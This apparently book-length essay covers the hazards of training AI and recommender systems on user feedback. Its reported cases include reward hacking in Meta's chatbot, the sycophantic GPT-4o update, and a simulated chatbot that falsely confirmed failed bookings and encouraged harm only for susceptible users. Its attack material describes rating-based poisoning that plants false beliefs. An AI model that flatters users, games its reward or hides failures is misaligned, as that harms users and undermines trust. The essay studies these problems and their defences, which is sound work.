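The increase in goodbyes is a clear case of reward hacking. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart, because people tend to send hearts as they leave. The chatbot learned to say goodbye to people who weren't leaving. The copy with the largest weight on hearts answered one user's gibberish with a cheerful farewell, and again each time the user typed more. Both copies trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Meta had chosen hearts partly because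 they were correlated with continued use, but training on them taught the chatbot to end conversations. Meta's character chatbot team later found the same bias in thumbs-up data.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, caused a more serious problem than an unwanted goodbye. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

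OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes, including to the use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because it can favour agreeable answers.

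Changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.2 points higher than a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.4 points higher. If only one new signal is added, with 20% of the total weight, the honest answer still wins, by 0.16 to 0.08. If both are added at 20% each, the primary signal's share falls to 60% and the flattering answer wins, by 0.16 to 0.12. An engineer who tested each new signal separately would see no problem. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's account gives no weights.

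Most of the evidence before the release was favourable. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no test for it in its release process. It chose to rely on the users' reactions over its testers' impressions.

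The A/B test was a weak check for this fault. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, so users who enjoyed flattery could reward it both in training and in the test. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

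The episode is good evidence that a large developer can release a sycophantic model despite extensive testing. It is weaker evidence about the effect of thumbs ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not report retraining the model without the new signal. OpenAI also says that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened generally.

### A chatbot that treats some users differently

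Both companies could spot the problem because the behaviour was common. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran an early simulation of a fault that would be harder to notice. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its answers. After each round, they trained it to make highly rated behaviour more likely and poorly rated behaviour less likely. They then collected new conversations and repeated the process. The experiments covered four settings:

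- **Therapy talk:** a user describes a harmful desire, such as taking drugs, and gives a good rating if the chatbot encourages it.
- **Booking assistance:** a user asks for a booking, such as a flight, but the booking software returns an error that the user can't see.
- **Action advice:** a user is unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who do it have a good experience, which can raise their later ratings.
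- **Political questions:** a user asks about a political issue in a way that reveals their own opinion.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. The chatbot encouraged drug use and theft, left out the drawbacks of dangerous choices, and agreed with even the most extreme political views. When a booking failed, users tended to give the chatbot bad ratings if it mentioned the error. It learned to confirm the booking anyway, to question whether the user should travel at all, or to ask for more details as if nothing had gone wrong. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, also became more harmful with this training.

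In therapy conversations, it is unrealistic to assume that every user would reward a chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour, so Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with a mixture of users, most of whom preferred sensible advice. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the chatbot learned to do this with that group while advising the others properly. It used clues in the users' background descriptions, some of which implied that a person was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The result held when the descriptions did not imply either trait.

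Training can favour a model that gives encouragement only to susceptible users, because this earns the most approval. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are susceptible and give a thumbs-up only to encouragement, while the other 980 give one only to sensible advice. Sensible advice for everyone earns 980 thumbs-up, encouragement for everyone earns 20, and giving each group what it prefers earns all 1,000. Switching from sensible advice for everyone to tailored answers raises the approval rate from 98% to 100%, which would look like a small improvement even though 20 people now get dangerous advice.

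Paid annotators are less exposed to this kind of targeting. A chatbot usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn to exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share. A user reveals much more during a conversation, and a memory feature can carry that information into later conversations.

### Why the safeguards sometimes backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into the training. In therapy conversations this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the mix. It did improve the chatbot's results on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the chatbot appeared safer than it was. The tests had already been poor at detecting the harmful behaviour. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored no worse than the original, probably because the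 test questions lacked the clues that triggered the harmful answers.

The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training, which often helped. But in booking assistance, the chatbot stopped giving false confirmations and learned to steer users away from booking instead. This steering is harder to catch because a question about the weather, for example, can be reasonable, and a user who decides not to travel won't discover that a booking failed.

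In therapy talk and political questions, the filter recognised most of the harmful conversations, yet the chatbot learned to produce them. It trained only on borderline cases that the filter had let through. Mild encouragement can get through a filter and earn a good rating, and an update that makes it more likely probably makes stronger encouragement more likely too. Filters that used a written set of principles or a five-point scale did not consistently do better, and neither did using the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid.

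Reading the chatbot's reasoning would not have been a reliable safeguard either. When Williams and colleagues had a trained chatbot write out private reasoning before it answered, the reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They call this motivated reasoning, after the human habit of finding arguments for what people already want to do. They warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so these passages don't establish that the chatbot intended to manipulate anyone.

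No real people took part in the experiments, and the researchers chose instructions that made the simulated users reward bad advice, so it isn't very surprising that the chatbot learned to give it. Williams and colleagues accept that their feedback doesn't represent real users in every setting, and describe the action-advice set-up as unrealistic. But they argue that a small minority of users who reward harmful answers is enough to teach a model to give them, as the 2% experiment shows, and that some real users probably do reward such answers. They add that repeating the experiment on real people would be expensive and perhaps unethical. They also cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real people about factual and coding questions.

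The reply addresses how many users are susceptible, but not how clear their feedback is. The simulated users rated every conversation by consistent rules, while real ratings are rare and noisy. If 2% of users are susceptible and 1% of conversations get a rating, one conversation in 5,000 has a rating from a susceptible user. A service with 100 million conversations a day would still collect 20,000 such ratings daily. That could be enough for a model to learn from, but the simulation can't show whether it is.

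### What real users approve of

In experiments, real people prefer agreement, at least to criticism. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* by testing how often 11 models take the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, and chose only posts where the community had blamed the poster. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. In an example reported by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular reply on Reddit explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

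The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an agreeable or a critical version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, the agreeable version was instructed to treat the person's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the critical version was instructed to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

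People who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than those who talked to the critical one. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. Yet they rated the agreeable version's answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use it again. In the two other experiments, which used imagined conflicts, the difference in rated quality reached 15%. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of the reply but didn't significantly reduce its effect on their judgement.

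These experiments compared approval with condemnation, so they don't show that people prefer flattery to a tactful answer that takes both sides seriously. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often read neutral replies as approval. The experiments also didn't involve training any models, so the suggestion that user ratings have probably already made chatbots more sycophantic is an inference. The inference is plausible because even a small preference can influence training if it is consistent across many ratings.

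Ratings from ordinary use show a similar pattern, with an important exception. *Who's in Charge?* analysed more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated, looking for three risks to a user's independence: Claude might distort the user's beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over personal decisions, for example by writing every message to a romantic partner. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these had a higher thumbs-up rate than average.

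When the conversation contained signs that harm had really occurred, ratings depended on the kind of harm. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-up than average. Users who had acted against their own values, or accepted a judgement that conflicted with them, gave far fewer. Many of these conversations included expressions of regret, such as a user saying that a message Claude had drafted "wasn't me". Someone who now believes in a conspiracy may not notice the harm, and may be grateful to the chatbot that confirmed the belief.

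The study can't show that users preferred the risky answers to safer ones, because each user rated only the conversation they had. People who ask for reassurance may also rate more generously in general. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, only about one in 1,300 had a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs. This rarity limits the total harm, but it also means an average approval rating would hardly change if the problem got worse.

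### How laboratories use ratings now

Human feedback is still central to training chatbots, according to *Who's in Charge?*, but developers often combine it with data generated from written rules or principles for the model's behaviour. Companies differ in how directly they use their own customers' reactions. Cursor trains its coding models on programmers' reactions and changes the reward when it discovers a hack, while Meta's character chatbot uses predicted ratings only to help select replies.

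After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when A/B tests looked good, and that it would sometimes ask volunteers to try a model before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a broader version of the problem, "verbalized metagaming", in which a model's written reasoning discusses how it will be graded or rewarded. The grader need not be a user, so a developer that relies less on thumbs ratings still has to check what its other graders reward.

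### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to give ratings a low weight. Meta's copy with a weight of 0.1 on hearts lost little helpfulness and didn't say goodbye repeatedly, and Han and colleagues consider it a healthy balance. But lowering the weight reduced the benefit more than the side effects. This copy achieved about 35% of the larger weight's gain in hearts, with about 62% of the increase in goodbyes and roughly the same increase in unsafe replies. A low weight can also become too high if other changes weaken the signals that limit the ratings' influence, as OpenAI believes happened with GPT-4o.

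A constraint would set a minimum standard that every reply must meet, however much approval it is likely to win. Suppose one reply scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.3 for likely approval, while another scores 0.6 and 1.0. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the second reply wins by 0.72 to 0.65. If the operator first rejects every reply with a helpfulness score below 0.7, the first one wins. Han and colleagues suggest a rule of this kind for hearts, expecting that a helpfulness model would rate a goodbye as acceptable at the end of a conversation but not in the middle. They did not test the rule. In their experiment, each reward model had its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness model apparently didn't score the replies that training selected for hearts.

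Constraints work only as well as the model that enforces them. In version 12 of Meta's character chatbot, training exploited a reward model built on annotators' choices. A false booking confirmation also looks helpful to any judge that can't see the error, so an independent judge needs information the user lacked, such as the record of what the booking software did. That record would expose a false confirmation, but recognising an unnecessary warning about the weather would take more careful judgement.

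A judge can also share the users' preferences. *Who's in Charge?* tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers had Claude generate 3,600 conversations that might invite answers undermining a user's independence, and kept the 360 that drew such answers most often in a trial run. Claude then wrote 32 answers to each, and the reward model chose among them. It chose answers that undermined independence about as often as random selection would have. That is better than the raw ratings would suggest, since those favoured risky conversations, but the reward model didn't correct the problem. The model that classified the answers was also inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small effect. Human experts may notice problems that automated judges miss, as OpenAI's testers did, but this helps only if their doubts can stop a release.

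Delayed ratings would give people time to see the consequences. A user who likes a drafted message on Monday may regret sending it by Friday. Users who expressed regret gave low ratings, which suggests that asking later would catch some of these cases. *Who's in Charge?* proposes training on long-term outcomes instead of immediate satisfaction, but only as future work. Later ratings would be fewer and harder to connect to a particular answer, and Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as continued use, are much harder to predict than hearts.

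Continued use would also be a poor substitute for asking people how things turned out, because Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to the version that told them they were right. Delaying the rating would not help much with false beliefs that users never discover. It could even increase the reward for influencing users, since a chatbot trained on next month's rating can raise that rating by changing what the user believes in the meantime. Williams and colleagues tried training on conversations of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training and expect longer-term manipulation to become more effective as training methods improve.

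## When users manipulate the feedback

Some users choose a response for its effect on the system rather than to show what they think, so even a deliberate click can be a misleading label. A listener may skip a song she enjoys so that her music app plays fewer like it. Freelancers may agree to word their profiles the same way so that a job site ranks them higher. A spammer may use stolen accounts to vote that his own messages are good. The listener is shaping her own results and the freelancers are pursuing a shared goal, but the spammer is corrupting a filter that other people rely on. Their actions can look alike in a log, so a defence against spammers may also discard feedback from people who mean no harm.

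### Paying to cross a threshold

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) analyses what happens when people change the facts a system uses to make decisions about them. Its example is a school that selects pupils partly by the number of books at home, because children from homes with many books tend to do well. Parents who learn this can buy books that nobody reads. This breaks no rule, but the number of books soon stops being a good predictor of how well a pupil will do.

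In one model of this manipulation, the operator first publishes a rule, and each person then changes their features only if the gain from a better decision exceeds the cost of the change. Suppose the pass mark on a test is 50, passing is worth 1, and each extra point costs 0.1. Someone with 45 points needs five more, which cost 0.5, so they raise their score. Someone with 35 needs fifteen more, which cost 1.5, so they stay where they are. Everyone with 41 to 49 points moves up to 50, and a person with exactly 40 would only break even.

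If people really need 50 points to be qualified, the operator can undo the gaming by raising the mark to 60.

| Honest score | With a pass mark of 50 | With a pass mark of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | Fails | Fails |
| 45 | Pays 0.5 and passes | Fails |
| 55 | Passes at no cost | Pays 0.5 and passes |
| 65 | Passes at no cost | Passes at no cost |

The higher mark passes almost exactly the people who are qualified, but those who honestly scored 50 to 59 now have to bear the cost of extra points to get a pass they had already earned. The burden is also uneven if the cost per point is higher for some people. At 0.2 a point, a person with an honest 54 can't gain the six points she needs and fails, while someone with an honest 51 and the ordinary cost passes.

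An operator who retrains on the altered scores may keep reacting to new manipulation. People who show exactly 50 points turn out to do badly, so the next model uses a higher cutoff, and a different group alters its scores to reach it. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) treats strategic classification as a case of performative prediction. It proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can always find even a local optimum, a rule that small changes can't improve.

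The problem is easier for some kinds of cost. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for finding a nearly optimal rule when the cost of moving from state *x* to state *y* has the form

max(0, *c*₂(*y*) − *c*₁(*x*)),

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ put a price on each state. Books fit this form, since going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of the extra 50. They tested the method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, with a rough estimate of the revenue a spammer would lose by changing a message. Removing a link to malware, for example, is expensive because the link was the point of the message. With even a small amount of gaming, the method was more accurate than a standard classifier, including when the cost estimates were well off. Operators often keep their rules secret instead, but secrets leak, and outsiders can work out a rule from its decisions.

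### Likes meant for the algorithm

Users can choose their responses to influence later recommendations. Suppose a viewer would get 1 unit of enjoyment from a cat video but expects that clicking on it would fill her next ten recommendations with cats. If each of those is worth 0.5 units to her and each recommendation from the usual mixture is worth 0.7, she would lose 2 units later by clicking, so she scrolls past. The system then logs a rejection of a video she would have enjoyed. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry point out in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* that recommenders commonly rely on the assumption that people would react to an item in the same way whatever algorithm had chosen it.

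Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this assumption with a music player they had built. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657. Each person listened to two five-minute sessions of randomly chosen hits, so nothing they did affected the songs they heard. The researchers changed only what they told people:

- Half expected personal recommendations at the end, while the rest believed the study was about the general public's taste.
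- Before the second session, a third learned that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, a third that it would pay more attention to listening time, and a third learned nothing new.

People who had heard about likes rated 11.7 songs on average in the second session, and those who had heard about listening time rated 6.4. Those who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who did not, skipped 3.0 more songs within five seconds, and clicked 6.9 more times on controls such as pause and back.

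The first result could partly reflect obedience, because telling people that likes matter comes close to asking for likes. The effect of expecting recommendations is harder to explain that way, since nobody had mentioned the pause button. But people who expect something at the end may just be more engaged. If participants were planning ahead, information about the algorithm should have mattered more to those who expected recommendations, and Cen and colleagues were surprised to find no strong sign of this. They suggest that people brought habits and beliefs from services such as Spotify. The experiment provides clear evidence that people's behaviour depends on what they believe about the algorithm, but weaker evidence that they were planning ahead.

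Participants described this behaviour more directly in their comments afterwards. One hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk. Others withheld a thumbs-up from songs they liked, kept several accounts so that a friend's link wouldn't affect their recommendations, or used private browsing to look something up without changing their preferences. About 47% described adapting their behaviour on real services, but this figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions and its results varied widely between them.

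Manipulated feedback can make an A/B test misleading. If a new recommender gets more likes, users may prefer its choices, or they may be liking more items to correct its recommendations.

### Viewers who avoid what they enjoy

Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, show that such behaviour can harm users even when a platform's goals match theirs exactly. In their model, a platform shows a new user a variety of content, observes what they watch, and then settles on one type to recommend. The main example has two groups of users, a majority and a minority, who both like most mainstream videos. The majority also likes majority videos, and the minority likes most minority videos.

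A minority viewer who happens to watch some mainstream videos and no minority ones looks the same as a majority viewer. Suppose she likes 90% of both kinds and cares twice as much about later recommendations as about the trial period. With the paper's other settings, watching every mainstream video she likes gives her a 19% chance of getting majority recommendations from then on. That risk lowers her expected enjoyment by about 0.35 units, while the mainstream videos add only 0.30, so she avoids all of them. Majority viewers have no such reason to avoid videos they like.

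The minority's viewing history then contains no mainstream videos, which makes its tastes look more extreme than they are. Haupt and colleagues prove that when there are two types of user, members of a group who exaggerate their tastes this way, instead of watching what they like, can't help the group's other members and may hurt them.

Each of the three proposed remedies has a drawback. The platform can assume that the minority is larger than it appears, but it will then misjudge more people in the majority. It can promise to ignore all viewing of mainstream videos, a kind of automatic incognito mode. Minority viewers could then enjoy these videos freely, but in the example some would later get worse recommendations because the platform would know less. The platform can also show new users videos that reveal more about their tastes, but they may enjoy these videos less.

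In the model, users know the platform's rule, but real users have to guess it. Their guesses still affect their behaviour. In the paper's survey of 100 American TikTok users, about 60% said they took steps to influence their feed, and around 30% said they would watch different things in a private mode. The respondents were paid online workers and older than typical TikTok users, so the percentages may not apply to TikTok's whole audience.

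### Groups with a shared aim

One person's data rarely changes a model that learns from millions, so people sometimes coordinate. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) cites social media users who shared screenshots of harmful posts instead of the originals, to avoid boosting them. Music fans coordinate too. *Sync or Sink* (2025) cites a 2021 news report about Taylor Swift fans who exchanged tips on making the old version of an album disappear when she released a new recording. It also cites a 2025 study of millions of fans who organise their actions around algorithms.

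Hardt and colleagues ask how large a group has to be. Suppose a fraction α of the people in the training data belong to the group, and all of them add the same unusual feature to their data, paired with the label they want. The group succeeds if the trained model gives that label to others who have the feature. The *critical mass* is the smallest α that achieves a chosen success rate *S*. If the firm trains the best possible classifier for its data, the critical mass is at most

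ξ / (1 − *S* + ξ),

where ξ is the share of ordinary data that already has the feature. For a feature that occurs once in 10,000 profiles and a success rate of 90%, this comes to about 0.1%. In a set of 30,000 profiles, about 30 people would be enough. Only three other profiles would have the feature, so almost all the evidence about it would come from the group.

Experiments agreed with the theory. Using almost 30,000 résumés from a freelancing site, the researchers trained a language model to tag each résumé with ten computing skills, and repeated the training more than 2,000 times under different conditions. The group needed fewer than 100 altered résumés for nearly perfect success if it could change both the text and the labels, and a few hundred if it could change only the text. The text-only case is more realistic when the firm assigns the labels itself. A better-trained model was easier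 to influence because it picked up the rare feature more reliably.

They describe this as a conflict of interest between a firm and the people who supply its data, not as an attack. Workers may have no other way to affect an algorithm that decides their pay. But an attacker could use similar techniques, and what benefits a group may harm others. If 50 freelancers get a skill tag they don't deserve, equally good freelancers outside the group lose work, and clients get worse matches.

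Coordination is also difficult. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) mentions free-riding, in which people leave the effort to others. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) finds that when several groups act on the same platform at once, the results depend on the groups' sizes and on how well their aims agree.

### Spammers who vote and users who report

Explicit feedback is an obvious target for attackers because operators often trust it most. Spammers can benefit from the same "not spam" click that helped the furniture shop whose message had landed in the wrong folder. In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider. Spammers had taken over ordinary people's accounts and used bots to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. The votes mislabelled spam as legitimate mail, so the provider took longer to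 block the computers that sent it. Their method, which groups similar accounts, identified 1.1 million accounts that spammers had probably taken over. It was nearly ten times as effective as the grouping methods providers had used to find accounts that send spam.

False complaints have the opposite effect, making good material look bad. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities about AI, written between November 2022 and June 2026. They found supporters and opponents of AI using reports, votes and copyright-detection tools against each other. If a platform trains its moderation software on such reports, the software may learn which side complains more rather than which posts break the rules.

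Some opponents of AI also plant faulty material on websites for AI developers' crawlers to collect. This made up only 4.6% of the anti-AI actions that Zhang and colleagues identified, and it affects the web text used for a model's initial training rather than user feedback.

### One user's ratings, everyone's chatbot

In experiments reported in *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), a simulated attacker who could only ask questions and rate answers, like any ordinary user, caused a model to favour false claims after training, including in conversations with other people. Developers have tended to see ratings as low-risk because the model, not the user, writes the answers used in training. They have also assumed that a few malicious ratings would disappear among the honest ones. The experiments challenge both assumptions.

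One test used multiple-choice questions about an invented animal, and the options included a false description and a statement that no such animal existed. The model chose the false description 5% of the time before training and up to 65% afterwards. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a routine check of overall ability would probably have missed the problem.

Success depended mainly on the number of false ratings, not on their share of the data. In one test, the model chose a false financial headline 34% of the time without false ratings and 73% of the time with them, even when honest ratings outnumbered false ones 100 to 1. Hillel and colleagues suggest that honest ratings on other subjects do little to contradict a false claim. The freelancers' rare feature had a similar advantage because very little other data related to it.

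The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. In most of these tests, its answers reverted to what it had learned before. Even when false ratings made up half of a larger dataset, it repeated the false claim only 16% of the time. Insecure programming habits were easier to introduce, perhaps because the model had already learned them and the training only had to make them more likely. The paper describes the effect of direct preference optimisation as comparable to that of its main training method, but it reports much lower figures for direct preference optimisation, 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% in open answers.

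The researchers used small open-weight models and trained them on all the false ratings. They could not test the safeguards of commercial services, which may discard suspicious ratings or use ratings only to choose between answers, as Meta's character chatbot does. The experiments establish that a common way of training has this weakness, but not that anyone has exploited it in a public chatbot.

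### Defences and the people they silence

The simplest defence is to limit what a single account can do. Fastmail's *What if “This is spam” really isn't?* explains to people who have reported a message by mistake that most internet providers look for several reports. This rule also protects against one malicious person, but it leads providers to ignore accurate reports of problems that affect few people. If a provider acts only after ten reports, it won't act against a fraudster who writes to just the eight members of a village club, even if all eight report the message.

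A chatbot operator could cap the number of ratings it uses from one account on any one subject. This would weaken the attack that Hillel and colleagues studied, but it would also discard valid ratings from a pharmacist who correctly marks 50 answers about a drug as wrong. A cap also gives little protection against someone who controls a million accounts.

*Reputation weights* give more influence to people whose past reports proved reliable, as in the filter that Zheleva, Kołcz and Getoor proposed. If one account has agreed with the final verdict on 95% of messages and another on 60%, the operator could count their next reports as 0.95 and 0.60. Newcomers have no record, so the operator has to guess their weight. If the guess is too low, their reports barely count, but if it is too high, attackers can gain influence by repeatedly opening new accounts. An attacker who steals an account may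 also keep its owner's good reputation.

Reputation can also penalise honest disagreement. The Hotmail study showed that recipients can disagree about whether the same message is spam, so a person with unusual tastes could lose influence by reporting them accurately. Honest people also make mistakes. Virus Bulletin (2006) describes members of the public who classified messages for a project called SpamOrHam. Many thought a genuine e-card was spam, and many thought a fraudulent message in PayPal's name was real. An operator who treated wrong votes as signs of malice would have suspected the people who most needed protection from fraud.

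*Anomaly detection* looks for unusual patterns, such as thousands of similar votes within an hour. Both bots and people with a common grievance can produce such patterns. If an update makes an app unusable with screen readers, blind users may organise a wave of complaints that looks like an attack. *Collective Altruism in Recommender Systems*, Data Skeptic's interview with the MIT researcher Ekaterina Fedorova, discusses how hard it is for platforms to distinguish coordinated people from bots. Rudeness isn't a reliable clue either, since people who posted about anti-AI actions were less likely to write toxic posts than others in the same Reddit community.

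Filtering can also remove valuable data. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) examines attacks on language-model training in which separate participants contribute answers. It rejects discarding answers with unusually high or low rewards, because a model still learning a task needs the rare good answer to improve. Harmful data can also look normal. Zhang and colleagues examined code from a service that deliberately gives crawlers faulty material. Although 66.5% of samples contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic, 93.6% passed a public filter for training data, compared with 95.0% of real code.

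Operators can compare feedback with labels they trust. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes defences at three stages. Operators can remove suspicious examples before training, reduce their effect during training, and afterwards use a small set of clean data to look for signs that someone has corrupted the model. For a spam filter, clean data might be messages that trained staff have labelled. If votes from a group of accounts repeatedly contradict those labels, the operator can stop using the votes without proving who cast them.

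A small trusted set labelled by staff is the strongest of these defences where a right answer exists, as with a fraudulent payment request. It is less suitable for newsletters or music, where the staff's labels may only replace the users' taste with their own. The set also can't cover every subject. For example, it won't include questions about an animal that an attacker has yet to invent.

Random polling avoids some of these problems. Hotmail's volunteers labelled messages that Hotmail had picked, at most one a day, so an attacker who joined could not choose a target or vote repeatedly. But the messages came from each volunteer's own mail, so a spammer could send his messages to accounts he controlled and wait to be asked to label them. To prevent this, the provider would have to choose the labellers at random too, and accept that many of them won't reply.

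## Testing updates and stopping a harmful loop

Once a system has been trained on a measure, a better score on that measure is weak evidence that the system has improved. Suppose a shop trains its chatbot on customer ratings, and the share of thumbs-up rises from 60% to 66%. The answers may be more accurate, but the chatbot may also be flattering people more, or the customers it disappointed may have stopped using it. The shop needs a measure it did not train on, such as how many customers write again about the same problem within a week.

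### Before everyone gets the update

The easiest check is a fixed test whose labels are made independently of user feedback. Suppose a shop's staff write 200 questions about returns and look up the answers in the shop's policy. The old version gets 90% right and the new one gets 86%. This gap could easily be due to chance, because its standard error is about three percentage points. With 2,000 questions, the standard error would be about one point, and the same gap would give the shop good reason to hold the update back.

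Fixed tests are good at finding lost skills and false answers on familiar subjects. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises makers of medical software to test on data not used in training. The test data should generally come from several sites that did not supply training data.

A test can only find the faults its makers thought to look for. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy before the GPT-4o update that it had to withdraw. Tests also become less reliable over time. If the shop tries 30 versions and releases the one with the best score, that version probably scored well partly by luck on those questions, so the shop should keep some questions in reserve. Staff must also correct the test's answers whenever the returns policy changes.

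In a staged release, the operator gives the update to perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. This limits the damage from a bad update and quickly reveals crashes and other common faults, but it can miss rare ones. If one conversation in 10,000 goes badly wrong, a first stage of 5,000 conversations has a 61% chance of containing no such case. Operators also learn little about the feedback loop from the early stages, because 1% of users supply only about 1% of the new training data. An update that will gradually narrow a recommender's choices may look harmless until everyone has it.

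### When two versions learn from each other

An A/B test of the old and new versions can expose reward hacking if it measures something other than the reward. Meta's engagement figures exposed it in version 12 of the company's character chatbot, and Meta then capped win rates.

Even a well-chosen measure can mislead if both versions keep training on everyone's responses during the test. Each version then learns from users' responses to what the other showed them. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting error *symbiosis bias*.

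Suppose a shop's current recommender gets 10 clicks per 100 visits. A new version sometimes recommends unfamiliar products and gets one fewer click as a result, but any version that trains on customers' responses to those products gets three more. If every customer had the new version, it would get 9 + 3 = 12 clicks per 100 visits, two more than the current one.

Now the shop gives each version to half of its customers and pools the data. Half of the customers supply half of the useful responses, so both versions gain 1.5 clicks. The current version scores 11.5 and the new one 10.5, so the shop rejects the new version even though it is the better recommender. The current version scored higher only because it also learned from the new version's experiments.

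These numbers fit Brennan and colleagues' simplest model, in which the error is the value of the current version's data minus that of the new version's, here 0 − 3 = −3. The same model also gives the results of two other designs.

| Design | New version | Current version | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version for everyone (the true comparison) | 12 | 10 | +2 |
| Half each, pooled data | 10.5 | 11.5 | −1 |
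| Half each, separate data | 10.5 | 10 | +0.5 |
| Whole towns, 80% of useful data from the same town | 11.7 | 10.3 | +1.4 |

Keeping each version's data separate stops the current version from benefiting from the new version's data, but each version learns from half as many people as it would after a full release. That hurts the new version more because its data are more valuable. A stricter design also divides the products, so customers with one version never see the other version's items. Each version then has a smaller catalogue, which can distort the comparison if one version makes better use of a large catalogue.

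Brennan and colleagues also simulated 100 users choosing among up to 1,000 items. In the worst cases, pooling made users appear to take up an algorithm's recommendations at nearly ten times the true rate. All the alternative designs reduced the error in the estimated treatment effect, but the best choice depended on the algorithms and settings.

### Four ways to train during a test

Si (2023), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, studies a video service that ranks videos by a weighted sum of its predictions of whether the user will finish a video and how long they will watch it. People tend to finish short videos and to spend longer on long ones, so a new version that gives less weight to finishing will recommend more long videos. If the test pools data from both versions, both prediction models train on this new mixture, and the current version's recommendations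 change too.

In the simulation, the weight on finishing fell from 10 to 9. Each test had 1.28 million users, half of whom got the new version, and Si ran the test 100 times for each way of training. Besides training on pooled and separate data, Si tried frozen models, which do not retrain during the test, and a method called weighted training. The table shows the results for the share of short videos.

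| Training during the test | Average error in the effect | Spread between repeated tests | False alarms with identical versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | +1.8 points | 0.2 points | 4% |
| Frozen models | +1.1 points | 0.1 points | 6% |
| Separate data | −0.3 points | 1.5 points | 94% |
| Weighted data | +0.2 points | 0.4 points | 45% |

The new version should reduce the share of short videos. The error for pooled data was positive, so the test understated the reduction. Freezing the models didn't solve the problem, because they would have adapted to the new mixture after a real release.

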